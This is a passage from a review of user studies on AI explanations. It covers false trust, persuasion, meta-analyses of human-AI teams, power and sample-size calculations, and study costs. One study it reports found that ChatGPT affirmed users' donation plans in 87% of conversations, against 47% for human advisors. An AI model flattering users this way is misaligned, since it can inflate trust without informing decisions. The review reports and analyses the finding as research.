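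Some explanations visibly contradicted themselves. The wrong answer about Brazil said that more than two thirds of South Americans live there, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants agreed with 69.7% of wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent explanations. Only three questions had contradictory explanations, so other features of those questions may have contributed to the difference.

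### Reasons that participants cannot verify

Palod and colleagues tested explanations on people who could rarely check the answer. They recruited five groups of 25 high school graduates and showed them problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Participants judged whether eight answers from the language model DeepSeek R1 were correct, and four were. The researchers defined false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong.

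| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | 47.3% |
| Arguments for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 40.9% |
| Summary of the model's reasoning text | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 43.6% |
| The model's full reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 41.9% |

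Palod and colleagues' figures only weakly support their conclusion that reasoning texts and one-sided arguments increase false trust and persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are correct. False trust was highest when people saw no explanation. The full reasoning text raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. Only the one-sided arguments raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers.

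Participants who saw arguments for and against the answer had the best results, accepting more right answers and fewer wrong ones. But each group made only about 200 judgments, so chance could produce a difference of almost ten points in accuracy between two groups. The largest difference in the table is 6.6 points. The experiment is too small to show that any of these explanations improved or harmed judgment.

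The measure of false trust also depends on the AI's accuracy. Someone who accepted every answer would have a false trust of 50% in this study, but only 10% with an AI that is right nine times in ten.

Krügel and colleagues removed the question of accuracy by asking about a moral dilemma. A runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a stranger off a bridge to stop it. The 1,269 participants read advice for or against pushing him, with or without an argument. The advice came from ChatGPT, but half of the participants read that it came from a moral advisor. The table shows how many judged it right to push him.

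| Advice | ChatGPT, with argument | ChatGPT, without | Moral advisor, with argument | Moral advisor, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 70% | 77% | 75% | 78% |
| Do not push | 27% | 23% | 18% | 19% |
| Difference | 43 points | 54 points | 57 points | 59 points |

ChatGPT's advice had a large effect in every version. Including an argument did not significantly change how much people followed the advice, and if anything the effect was slightly smaller with one. But among people who followed the advice, those who read an argument rated the advice as more plausible (4.31 against 3.49 on a scale from 0 to 6).

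This seems to conflict with the results of Kim and colleagues, whose explanations did increase agreement, but the difference may come from the tasks. Krügel and colleagues suspect that people facing a dilemma welcome any advice that relieves them of the choice. Kim and colleagues asked factual questions, which have correct answers, and some of their participants wrote that a one-sentence answer felt incomplete. Krügel and colleagues also chose their dilemma because advice had strongly influenced people's answers to it before. Their result shows that advice can be highly persuasive without reasons, but not that reasons never matter.

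### Trust ratings without a change in behavior

People can also trust one advisor more than another and still make the same decisions. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another participant and some with nobody. The final sample of 572 included the human advisors, and about 420 people made a donation decision.

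Participants rated ChatGPT as much more trustworthy (d = 0.92) and convincing (d = 0.91) than the human advisors. Yet donations averaged £25.80 after advice from ChatGPT, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 without advice, and none of the differences was significant. The evidence that advice had no effect is weak. For ChatGPT against no advice, the data were only 2.4 times as likely if there was no difference as if there was one, and the results are compatible with ChatGPT's advice changing the average donation by anything from a decrease of about £10 to an increase of £1. Only the groups with advice stated a preference before the conversation, which may also have affected their decisions.

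ChatGPT and the human advisors recommended almost the same donations, averaging £36.70 and £35.90. Someone who trusted ChatGPT more had little reason to donate a different amount if a human would have suggested the same. ChatGPT also affirmed the person's plans in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisors. This could have raised ChatGPT's ratings without changing anyone's mind. The experiment is another case where trust ratings did not predict behavior, although it did not vary explanations.

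Studies of explanations still often measure users' ratings. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, showed 128 people charts and heatmaps from several explanation methods, with and without a text written by a language model. The text raised participants' ratings of their trust by 0.26 points and of their understanding by 0.35 points on five-point scales. Participants did not have to decide whether to follow a recommendation, so these gains could accompany better decisions, worse ones or no change.

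Measuring reliance avoids this problem but does not show whether the reliance was justified. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), counterfactual explanations with ranges of values increased reliance compared with no explanation. The effect disappeared when the researchers hid important features of the case. All groups then relied on the AI in most scenarios, perhaps because they had little other information.

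### How closely participants read

If participants barely read an explanation, its presence or appearance is more likely to have influenced them than its reasons. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues noticed this problem only after collecting their data for *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025). They had asked people to predict whether university students would graduate or drop out, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right on 11 of 15 cases. The analysis covers 283 participants.

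In one part of the study, the researchers hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer inside an explanation. Of those who saw it, 87% did not follow the instruction. In 44.8% of all cases, people spent less than five seconds on the explanation.

The failed check exaggerates the problem because it appeared in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with everyone's first answer, and the researchers themselves consider it too well hidden. Participants spent about half as long on their final decision when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed. That is a sensible way to save time, but it makes them least likely to notice an error they share with the AI. Quick decisions were not less accurate either. Final decisions made in under two seconds were correct 75.1% of the time, compared with 66.8% for those that took more than 20 seconds, probably because people spent longer on harder cases.

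When the AI disagreed with their first answer, participants switched in 48% of the cases where it was right and 34% of those where it was wrong, so they were somewhat selective. Participants without experience of AI were much less selective when given text explanations, switching in 76.7% of the cases where the AI was right and 73.3% of those where it was wrong. The text seems to have influenced this group mainly by persuasion, although the paper reports these rates only as descriptive results.

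The estimated odds of switching were also 6.5 times as high with text and 4.9 times as high with bar charts as without an explanation. These estimates are very imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals from 2.0 to 21.7 for text and from 1.2 to 20.7 for bar charts. The comparison is also confounded because the groups took part in different rounds of the study. The group without explanations took part in the first round, where the researchers wrote the AI's suggestions, while the text and bar charts explained a real model in the second round.

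Researchers can use reading times and hidden checks to find out whether participants had a chance to use the content, but not whether they understood it. Several checks are better than one, and each should appear where participants have a reason to read, such as when the AI disagrees with them.

### Meta-analyses

A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments. *Explain To Decide* (2023) reports that Schemmer and colleagues (2022) reviewed 44 studies from nine papers and found explanations more effective for text than for tables of data. According to Mishra and colleagues' summary of the meta-analytic evidence, AI assistance improved performance, but explanations had no effect beyond that of predictions alone.

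Other researchers, such as Truss and colleagues, cite meta-analytic evidence that explanations do improve performance. The difference is probably due to the baseline. If people who see a prediction with an explanation are compared with people working alone, the improvement includes the benefit of the prediction. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) reports an experiment with two datasets in which predictions alone generally made people more accurate, and the evidence for an extra benefit from explanations was inconclusive.

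In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) analyzed more than 100 experiments, comparing people working with an AI against the better of the two working alone. The combinations did worse on average, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). They did worse than the better of the two alone when that was the AI, and better when it was the people.

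One reason for the losses may be that people switch to the AI's answer regardless of who is right. If people's accuracy alone is h, the AI's is a, and people switch in this way in a share s of disagreements, their final accuracy is h + s(a − h). This lies between h and a, so the combination cannot beat the better of the two. For the combination to outperform both, as it did in the experiments where people were better than the AI, people must switch more often when the AI is right than when it is wrong. An improvement over both is therefore better evidence of good judgment than an improvement over people alone.

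*AutoAnalysis* (2026) found a somewhat larger average loss of 0.35 standard deviations (0.18 to 0.52). In this project, AI agents search for new experiments, extract the results and update the meta-analysis with little human involvement. Its interval overlaps with that of Vaccaro and colleagues, so the two results do not show that combinations have become worse. Errors by the agents could also affect the estimate.

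These two averages compare human-AI combinations with people alone or AI alone, so they do not measure what an explanation adds to a prediction. Schemmer and colleagues' work is more relevant to that question, but it is older and covers only nine papers. A finding of no average effect can also hide benefits in some tasks and harm in others. According to *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), experiments have generally failed to confirm that explanations help people rely on AI more appropriately, which does not rule out exceptions.

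### Explanations that make checking cheaper

Vasconcelos et al. provide the main evidence for such exceptions. They argue that whether people follow wrong advice depends both on how much they trust the AI and on how they weigh the effort of checking the advice against the benefit of catching an error. On this view, an explanation reduces over-reliance if it makes checking easy enough to be worth the effort.

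Suppose an AI is wrong on one case in five and each mistake costs a participant $1. A perfect check is then worth 20 cents per case on average. If solving the problem takes effort that the participant values at 50 cents, accepting the advice is the better choice. An explanation that is tedious to read might lower the cost of checking to 30 cents, and the participant would still accept. One that lowers it to 5 cents makes checking worthwhile. (These amounts are invented.)

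The researchers tested the idea in five experiments with 731 participants, who had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Solving a large maze is slow, but checking whether a highlighted route runs into a wall is easy. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard and the explanation was easy to use. A larger reward for correct answers also reduced it. Johnson found no such effect in a small experiment on stakes, but the participants saw no explanations and so had no easy way to check the advice.

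This account could explain why so many other experiments found no benefit. People may not check an explanation if checking it takes as much effort as solving the task. The account also fits the better results for responses with visible contradictions or useful sources, and the experiment by Cohen and colleagues in which written explanations helped people with LSAT questions. Readers of those questions could compare the AI's argument with the text in front of them.

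Mazes are an unusually favorable test because a correct route proves that the answer is right, and many explanations offer no such proof. In the loan experiment, the panel could link "missed payment in March" to the payment record, so that an officer could check in seconds whether the system had misread it. She would catch more errors of that kind, but she still could not check whether the applicant will repay the loan, and an accurate list of reasons might make her more willing to accept a bad prediction.

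## How many participants a comparison needs

Many of the experiments described so far found no significant difference between conditions, and several had only 20 to 40 people in each group. Finding no significant difference can mean that the explanations made no difference, or that the groups were too small to reveal one. To find out which is more likely, researchers can calculate the smallest difference their study could detect, ideally before they recruit anyone.

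### From effect size to sample size

The calculation uses the effect size d, which is the difference between two condition means divided by the standard deviation across participants. Suppose accuracy in the loan experiment has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, and an explanation raises the average from 65% to 68%. The effect size is then 3/15 = 0.2, and the average participant makes 0.6 more correct decisions over 20 applications.

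With n people in each group, chance makes the observed difference vary from study to study. The standard deviation of this variation, called the standard error, is √(2/n) in the same units as d. A test at the 5% significance level counts a difference as significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true difference were exactly 1.96 standard errors, half of all studies would fall short of the threshold and miss it. To reach significance in 80% of studies, the usual target for statistical power, the true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors larger:

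d = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/n)

Solving for n gives

n per group = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

A comparison needs about 63 people per group for d = 0.5, 393 for d = 0.2 and 1,570 for d = 0.1. Halving the effect size quadruples the number of people needed, because that number is proportional to 1/d².

Researchers have to choose d before they know the result. Brysbaert (2019), in *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?*, warns against taking it from a pilot study or from published results. He plots studies that compared the vocabulary of older and younger adults. In the large studies, older adults consistently knew more words, but studies with about 20 participants gave effect sizes anywhere from −1.5 to 2.5. Published effects tend to be too large because journals favor significant results. With 20 people per group, as in the second experiment by Cohen and colleagues,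 an observed difference must be at least 0.64 standard deviations to be significant. If the true effect is 0.2, every significant result from such a study exaggerates it at least threefold.

A better starting point is the smallest effect that would matter. Brysbaert suggests an effect size of 0.4 as a first estimate for psychology, which requires about 100 people per group. In the loan experiment, that equals an improvement of six percentage points. A bank with many thousands of applications might find a three-point improvement worthwhile, and its researchers would then need four times as many participants.

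### A benchmark of ten methods

A benchmark compares many methods on the same test. With ten conditions, there are 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs to compare. If all ten were equally good and researchers tested each pair at the 5% level, they could expect two or three significant differences by chance alone.

The Bonferroni correction prevents this by dividing the 5% by the number of tests. Each of the 45 pairs then needs a p-value below about 0.11%, which raises the 1.96 in the formula to 3.26. For d = 0.2, the formula gives about 842 people per condition, or 8,420 for one task. A benchmark with three tasks and new participants for each would need more than 25,000 people. Even then, the 80% power applies to each pair separately, so the study would probably miss some real differences if there were many.

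Researchers can reduce the number of tests by comparing each of nine methods only with a control, such as the prediction alone. Nine tests require about 654 people per condition, or 6,540 in total. Since every comparison uses the control group, making that group larger can reduce the total. With 1,308 people in the control group and 436 in each of the others, the study needs 5,232 people for the same power. However, this design does not show which method is best. If method A beats the control and method B doesn't, B may still be almost as good as A.

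All of these totals are illustrative. They assume an effect size of 0.2, one score per person and a between-subjects design.

A rough ranking can take fewer people than a test of every pair. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026) compares speech systems for Indian languages by asking raters which of two recordings they prefer. About 200 raters for five systems, or about 100 for seven, were enough to produce a ranking that closely matched the one from the full data. The scores behind the rankings were still imprecise with that many raters, so small gaps between neighboring systems were unreliable.

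Seven systems needed fewer raters than five, probably because a ranking counted as stable at a rank correlation of at least 0.95, which allows more mistakes in a longer list. Swapping two neighbors in a ranking of seven lowers the correlation only to 0.96, which still passes, while the same swap in a ranking of five lowers it to 0.90.

Preference studies often lack power too. In *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, Lee (2026) analyzed large datasets of people's preferences between generative models and found that most comparisons would need far more judgments than researchers usually collect. He concludes that inconclusive results often come from low power rather than equally good models.

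### Ways to need fewer people

A within-subjects design saves the most, because differences in general ability cancel out. The saving depends on the correlation ρ between a person's scores in the two conditions. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, show that the comparison behaves as if the effect size were d/√(1 − ρ), so the total number of people is

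N = 2(1 − ρ)(1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

If each person is tested under both conditions, detecting an effect of d = 0.2 takes 197 people when the two scores have a correlation of ρ = 0.5, compared with 786 in two separate groups. If the scores are uncorrelated, testing each person twice still halves the total, because each person provides two scores.

The table applies this to the benchmark, again with d = 0.2 and ρ = 0.5.

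| Design | Tests | People in total |
|---|---|---|
| Two conditions, separate groups | 1 | 786 |
| Ten conditions, separate groups, all pairs | 45 | 8,420 |
| Nine methods against an equal-sized control group | 9 | 6,540 |
| Nine methods against a control group three times as large | 9 | 5,232 |
| Ten conditions, each person works in five | 45 | about 950 |
| Ten conditions, each person works in all ten | 45 | 421 |

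The design in the last row needs few participants, but each person would have to judge 100 applications to see ten with every method. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, people accepted more wrong suggestions as a session of 50 items went on. What people learn from one method can also carry over to the next. The design with five conditions per person is a compromise, in which researchers rotate the combinations so that every pair of methods appears together equally often.

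A hierarchical model (also called a multilevel or mixed-effects model) is another way to reduce the number of participants needed. It estimates the effects of people, items and methods together, and it can treat the effects of the ten methods as varying around a common average. Suppose there are 100 people per condition, so that each method's mean has a standard error of 0.1, and the true effects of the methods also have a standard deviation of 0.1. Half of the variance in the observed means is then noise. If one method appears to be 0.3 above average, the model reduces the estimate to 0.15. On average, these estimates are about as accurate as raw means from 200 people per condition. The benefit is smaller in practice, because the model has to estimate the spread of the true effects from only ten methods. The model also underestimates how far a truly exceptional method is from the average.

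A comparison can need more participants when the analysis accounts for a source of variation that simpler methods ignore. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) compares analyses that track each rater's behavior across items with analyses that do not. Tracking raters raised the budget needed for significant results, and on one dataset the best number of raters rose from 40 to 100.

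Sequential testing can reduce the number of participants by letting researchers stop early. If they test the results at the halfway point and again at the end, using the 5% threshold both times, the chance of a false positive rises to about 8%. A threshold of 2.94% at each test brings it back to 5%. For d = 0.2, the maximum group size then rises from 393 to 436, but the study has about a 46% chance of stopping at 218. The average is about 335 people per group, 15% fewer than 393. If the true effect is 0.4, the study will almost always stop at the halfway point. If there is no effect, it will nearly always run to the end and use more people than a study with a fixed size. Researchers could limit that increase by also stopping when the halfway result makes a significant final result very unlikely, though this would slightly reduce power.

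### Why more people cannot replace more items

These calculations treat participants as a sample of all the people who might have taken part. The 20 loan applications are a sample too, because researchers want to know whether explanations help with applications in general. Explanations may help a lot with some applications and do harm with others, so a different 20 could give a different result.

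Suppose two groups of n people judge the same m items. The variance of the difference between the groups' average scores is then

2P/n + 2R/(nm) + V/m

P is the variance in accuracy between people, R is the remaining variance in single answers, and V is the variance of the explanation's benefit from item to item. Judd and colleagues include this item-by-condition variation in their general model. The first two terms shrink as the number of people grows, but the third does not depend on the number of people and shrinks only as the number of items grows.

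The next table shows how much this matters. It assumes standard deviations of 10 percentage points between people, 45 for single answers, and 10 for the benefit across items. These values are invented but plausible for yes-or-no decisions. The last column gives the smallest average benefit the study would detect with 80% power.

| People per group | Items | Smallest detectable benefit |
|---|---|---|
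| 100 | 10 | 11.2 points |
| 1,000 | 10 | 9.1 points |
| Unlimited | 10 | 8.9 points |
| 100 | 40 | 6.6 points |
| 1,000 | 40 | 4.7 points |
| Unlimited | 40 | 4.4 points |

With ten items, a tenfold increase in participants improves the study only slightly. A study with 100 people per group and 40 items beats one with unlimited people and ten items. If the true average benefit is five points, a study with ten items cannot have more than about a 35% chance of detecting it, however many people take part. (An exact test would be stricter with so few items, so the figures for ten items are slightly optimistic.)

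Many researchers average each participant's answers and compare the averages with a t-test, which leaves out the V/m term. Judd and colleagues warn that this seriously inflates the number of false positives. If the explanation in the ten-item example had no average benefit across all possible applications, the t-test would still find a significant difference in about 23% of studies with 100 people per group and about 64% of studies with 1,000. Adding participants makes the problem worse because the test becomes more likely to detect differences that are real for those ten applications but would not hold for others.

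Researchers can use more items without making sessions longer. For example, they can prepare 40 applications and show each participant ten of them, so that every application appears equally often in each condition. If a hierarchical model then removes the differences in difficulty between applications, a study with 100 people per group can detect a benefit of about 8.2 points. That is a smaller benefit than a study with 1,000 people could detect if they all judged the same ten applications. Marusich and colleagues used a version of this design, in which each participant judged 20 cases drawn at random from a pool of 46.

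Research on reaction times also supports short sessions. Miller (2023), in *How Many Participants?*, simulated experiments from eight large datasets, keeping the total number of trials fixed. For most of the 19 effects, testing many people on a few trials each gave more power than testing a few people on many trials. This result concerns how to divide trials among people, not how many different items to use, so it is compatible with a large pool of items.

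The best balance between items and ratings per item can depend on the outcome measure. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) simulates comparisons of two models against human judgments. Extra ratings per item helped more than extra items when the measure was based on the average size of the errors, but extra items helped more when the measure counted the items on which each model won. With 1,000 items, the error measure still needed at least 25 ratings per item, or 25,000 in total, which few test sets have.

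In some studies, the sample size is the number of items rated. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) tests whether automated quality scores match people's ratings of the same explanations. Each explanation provides one data point, so the sample was 25 or 30 explanations per dataset. This gave 80% power only for correlations of at least 0.50. The researchers justify this by arguing that a metric with a weak correlation would be a poor substitute for human ratings. But a correlation of 0.4 is not weak, and the study could easily have missed it.

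Researchers can also choose items that resemble one another. Lee found that curated benchmarks, which limit the differences between prompts, reduced the variance from prompts by a factor of 1.5 and made differences between models easier to detect. However, the result then applies to a narrower range of cases. A replication needs new items as well as new participants, as *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* recommends. If it reuses the original items, it may just reproduce their quirks.

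### Testing whether explanations help more when the AI is wrong

Designers usually hope that explanations will help people catch the AI's mistakes. To test this, researchers must compare the explanation's benefit on wrong recommendations with its benefit on correct ones. This comparison is a difference between two differences, each with its own error.

In the loan experiment, the system is right on 14 applications and wrong on 6. Suppose participants without an explanation decide correctly on 70% of the applications the system gets right and 50% of those it gets wrong. If the only noise is chance variation in their answers, about 70 people per group are enough to detect an overall improvement of five percentage points. Detecting a benefit that is five points larger on the wrong recommendations than on the correct ones takes about 356 people per group. Most of the increase comes from the six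 wrong recommendations, because a score based on six answers varies a lot by chance.

The real number is probably higher, because people differ in how readily they accept recommendations. These differences make the gap between the two scores vary widely from person to person, even if overall accuracy does not. Making ten recommendations right and ten wrong would reduce the 356 to about 289, but the AI would then be right only half the time.

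Crossed designs also need large samples to detect interactions. Suppose researchers want to know whether text helps one explanation method more than another, and they assign a separate group to each of the four combinations. Detecting an interaction of d = 0.2 requires about 785 people per group, or 3,140 in total, four times the 786 needed to detect a difference of that size between two groups. If the interaction is half as large, the total quadruples again.

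To conclude that an explanation helps people catch errors, researchers need to test directly whether its benefit is larger when the AI is wrong than when it is right. They sometimes test the two cases separately instead, and draw this conclusion after finding a significant benefit only when the AI is wrong. But two almost equal benefits can have p-values on opposite sides of the 5% threshold.

### Sample sizes in published studies

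Peters and Carman (2023), in *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, reviewed 220 user studies published between 2012 and mid-2022. They found that 194 (88.2%) gave no reason for their sample size, even though a limited budget or the size of an earlier study counted as a reason. Of the 126 purely quantitative studies, 111 reported no power analysis.

Studies that justified their sample size tended to have larger samples, but the correlation was weak (0.18). A study that gave no justification may still have had a large enough sample. Some researchers may also have run a power analysis without reporting it, though Peters and Carman doubt this because researchers have good reason to report one.

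The reviewers also checked how broadly the studies stated their conclusions. In 150 of the 220, at least one conclusion applied to people or users in general, such as a claim that "people" prefer one kind of explanation. Of these, 127 had no sample-size justification. Among the quantitative studies, those with broad conclusions did not have significantly larger samples than the rest (p = 0.061), though they did when the reviewers excluded papers without peer review (p = 0.027). A larger sample also would not fix the problem of studying the wrong people. Of the 152 studies aimed at lay users, 107 did not appear to ask whether participants had a technical background.

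*Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) identifies 128 papers that tested explanations on people, and 13 of them did not report how many people took part.

Recent studies show how much a power analysis depends on its assumptions. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) planned for about 53 people in each of six conditions, three for each of two explanation types. It assumed an effect of f = 0.25, where f measures the spread among group means and equals half of d when there are two equal groups. With that effect, 53 people per condition give 80% power to detect some difference among the three conditions. A test of a single pair has 80% power only if the difference is at least about 0.54 standard deviations, or 0.63 after a Bonferroni correction for the three pairs.

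*Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), a study of loan applications, lists several power analyses for its different tests, which give required sample sizes of between 100 and 286 participants. The paper describes both d = 0.25 and f = 0.25 as medium effects, but with two equal groups an f of 0.25 corresponds to a d of 0.5. By the formula above, a simple comparison of two groups would need 63 people in each for d = 0.5 and 252 for d = 0.25, so a researcher who confuses the two measures could recruit only a quarter of the people needed.

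Marusich and colleagues had 80 people per explanation condition, more than many studies in this field, and found no significant difference in accuracy. With groups of this size, an uncorrected test of two conditions has an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of about d = 0.44. With a Bonferroni correction for all six pairs of conditions, the effect would have to be about 0.55 for the same chance. Each person made 20 decisions, so chance alone would give the accuracy scores a standard deviation of about ten percentage points, which makes an effect of 0.44 an improvement of at least four or five points. If the true effect were 0.2, the uncorrected test would miss it about three times out of four. The result is therefore good evidence only against a large effect of narrative explanations on accuracy in these tasks.

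### A comparison of nine vision models

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested whether people find the inner workings of newer and larger image classifiers easier to understand. Their user study, one of the few as large as a benchmark, covered nine models and 767 units, which are parts of a network that respond more strongly to some images than to others.

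Participants saw nine images that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then picked which of two new images would activate it more. Guessing would be right half the time. The task resembles forward simulation, except that participants predict the activation of one unit instead of the model's output. The 18 example images were natural photographs in one version of the task and synthetic images in the other, which an algorithm had generated to produce especially strong or weak activation.

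The researchers first ran a pilot with themselves and other members of their lab to compare two models. The models differed by 10 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 15 points across units, so d was 0.67. A pilot like this estimates the true effect poorly, for the reasons Brysbaert gives. But the researchers also argued that 10 points was the smallest difference that would matter in practice, which is a better basis for planning.

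The researchers set the significance level at 1%, to allow for up to five tests, and the power at 95%. The sample size here is the number of units, not people, because the question is whether one model's units are easier to understand than another's. The power analysis gave a minimum of 86 units per model. They also wanted 30 answers per unit, so that each unit's score would be reasonably precise, and decided that one person could complete 40 trials. They settled on 84 units, which divides evenly: 84 × 30 / 40 = 63 people for each model and version of the task.

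More than 1,900 people contributed usable data to the full study, which also included harder versions of the task. The researchers collected 133,310 responses and rejected 57,310 of them (43%), mostly because participants failed quality checks. If the benchmark of ten methods lost data at this rate, it would have to recruit almost 14,800 people to keep 8,420. But the loss varies greatly between studies. The *Explanation Navigator* study excluded only 4 of its 320 participants.

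With natural images, people chose correctly about 80% of the time for all nine models, and most differences between models were not significant. The newest models did no better than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old. The study did detect larger effects. Natural images helped people more than synthetic ones for every model tested with both. With synthetic images, a ResNet-50 trained to resist manipulated inputs beat all the other models except GoogLeNet.

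Comparing every pair of the nine models takes 36 tests, while the original plan had five. The researchers used the Holm correction, which compares the smallest p-value with 5%/36, the next smallest with 5%/35, and so on. Even at the strictest threshold, 84 units per model give roughly an 85% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between two models, but only about a 15% chance of detecting a 5-point difference. The study therefore supports the claim that scale did not bring a large improvement, but several models could differ by a few points. To show that two models are practically equal, researchers would need a confidence interval for the difference that lies entirely between −10 and +10 points.

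Detecting 5-point differences with 80% power would take about 294 units per model. At 30 answers per unit, that means 221 people per model instead of 63, or almost 2,000 for the natural images alone. But most of those answers would go toward measuring each unit precisely, which matters little when comparing models. A rough calculation suggests that with five answers per unit, the study would need 642 units but only about 81 people per model. This assumes that people are right 80% of the time and that the 15-point standard deviation already includes the noise from 30 answers. Spreading the answers over more units would therefore have let the researchers detect differences half as large with about 30% more people. However, they would have learned less about each unit, and their dataset would have been less useful for developing automated measures.

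The choice of test images mattered more than the choice of model. The main experiment used the two new images that activated each unit most and least, which made the task as easy as possible. For two of the models, the researchers repeated the experiment with slightly less extreme images. Accuracy fell sharply with natural examples and almost to chance with synthetic ones. Units that people understood well in the easy task were not reliably easy to understand in the harder one.

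## What studies cost in money, time and expert labour

User studies can be very cheap, although a comparison that needs 8,420 participants sounds too expensive for most research groups. Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) present *HIVE*, an open-source framework for testing explanations of image classifiers, and argue that researchers can budget for participants as they do for computing. One of their studies cost $70 for 50 participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online jobs. Participants saw four possible classifications of a photograph, each with a Grad-CAM heatmap, and picked the one they thought was correct.

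That figure seems to cover pay alone, because 50 people working for an average of 6.9 minutes at $12 an hour earn $69. The researchers say the real obstacles are usually the time, effort and expertise needed to design a study and build its interface. They ran 19 such studies with 950 people, and the reported durations suggest total pay of $1,250 to $2,600.

### A $70 study and a $42,100 comparison

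Other studies pay more per person. *OpenHEXAI* (Ma, Lai and colleagues, 2024) budgeted $2,000 for a study with 371 people, or about $5.39 each. The table uses a round $5 and HIVE's $1.40, before any platform fees.

| Study | People | At $1.40 each | At $5 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One method against chance | 50 | $70 | $250 |
| Ten methods, 50 people each | 500 | $700 | $2,500 |
| Ten methods, all pairs, d = 0.2 | 8,420 | $11,788 | $42,100 |
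| The same on five tasks, with new people for each | 42,100 | $58,940 | $210,500 |

The $70 study tests whether people shown an explanation do better than guessing, while the $42,100 comparison tests whether ten explanation methods differ from each other. On bird photographs that the model had classified correctly, people with Grad-CAM heatmaps picked the right option 71.2% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Fifty people are plenty to detect a gap that large. But a comparison of ten methods with 50 people each, corrected for 45 tests, could reliably detect only differences of about 0.82 standard deviations or more. Scores in HIVE often had a standard deviation of around 30 percentage points, which makes the smallest detectable difference about 25 points. With 8,420 people, it would fall to about six points.

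Researchers pay participants for their time, so a design that needs fewer people does not always save much money. If everyone worked with all ten methods, the comparison would need only 421 people, but each would judge 100 applications instead of ten. This would cut the number of participants by 95% but total pay by only half, to $21,050 at $5 per ten applications.

### Work that participant pay leaves out

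Studies with more participants spend more on pay, and each added method or task requires more design work. Kim, Meister and colleagues built a separate interface for each of their four methods. One method, ProtoTree, classifies an image by comparing it with small example patches, in up to ten steps through a decision tree with 511 branching points. Pilot participants found this overwhelming, so the researchers simplified the task before the main study. They showed participants the model's path up to the last two steps, let them make those two decisions themselves, and added a lesson on decision trees with practice exercises. The ProtoTree result therefore applies to this simplified version.

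Each new task also needs its own test cases with known answers, instructions and usually a pilot. This work is needed however small the study is, and so is ethics review. Ma and colleagues warn that their approval does not cover other people's studies, even those that use the same software, so every team has to apply to its own institution.

Exclusions raise the cost per usable participant. If researchers lost 43% of their recruits, as Zimmermann and colleagues did, they would have to pay almost 14,800 people for the ten-method comparison, which would cost about $73,900 instead of $42,100.

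Researchers also cannot freely reuse participants, because what people learn from one method can carry over to the next. This matters little on a platform with many thousands of members, but a study in a hospital department or a bank's loan office can quickly run out of participants.

Finally, the results can go out of date. If someone proposes an eleventh method, researchers can test it against a new control group with 786 people, for $3,930. If developers replace the underlying model, its errors and all the explanations may change, and the researchers may have to repeat the whole comparison.

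### Crowd participants who answer with AI tools

Some online participants now let a language model write their answers. *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys* (2025) compares seven survey studies and reports a significantly higher share of AI-generated answers in those conducted after 2022.

For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) gave a survey about drones and privacy to 250 people in the United States, recruited through different platforms, in July and August 2025. They recorded what participants typed, copied and pasted. They flagged anyone who had copied survey text and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, who had pasted text at least once per open-ended question, or who admitted using AI. The researchers flagged 8% of 50 participants on Prolific, a platform aimed at academic research, and 83.7% of 49 on MTurk.

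The researchers could not confirm who had used AI, and the Prolific figure represents only four people. But the gap between the platforms is far too large to be due to chance. About 41% of the MTurk participants also had closely related internet addresses, compared with none on Prolific, so some of them may not have been independent people.

Xu and Malkin paid all participants, including those who were flagged, so at $1.25 per survey, each unflagged response cost $1.36 on Prolific and $7.67 on MTurk. HIVE's $70 study also used MTurk. If the same share of its participants were flagged today, researchers would need to recruit about 307 people to keep 50, and would pay all of them about $430 in total.

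Leaving such participants in the data is expensive too. If a share c of participants respond in a way that has nothing to do with the explanation, the average effect shrinks from d to (1 − c)d, and the required sample grows by a factor of 1/(1 − c)². With c = 8%, the ten-method comparison would need about 9,950 people. If researchers could identify and remove exactly those participants, they would need to recruit about 9,150, which would save about $4,000. But two researchers who each spent a minute on every participant's answers would need about 305 hours between them. Automatic checks make more sense at this scale, once someone has built and tested them.

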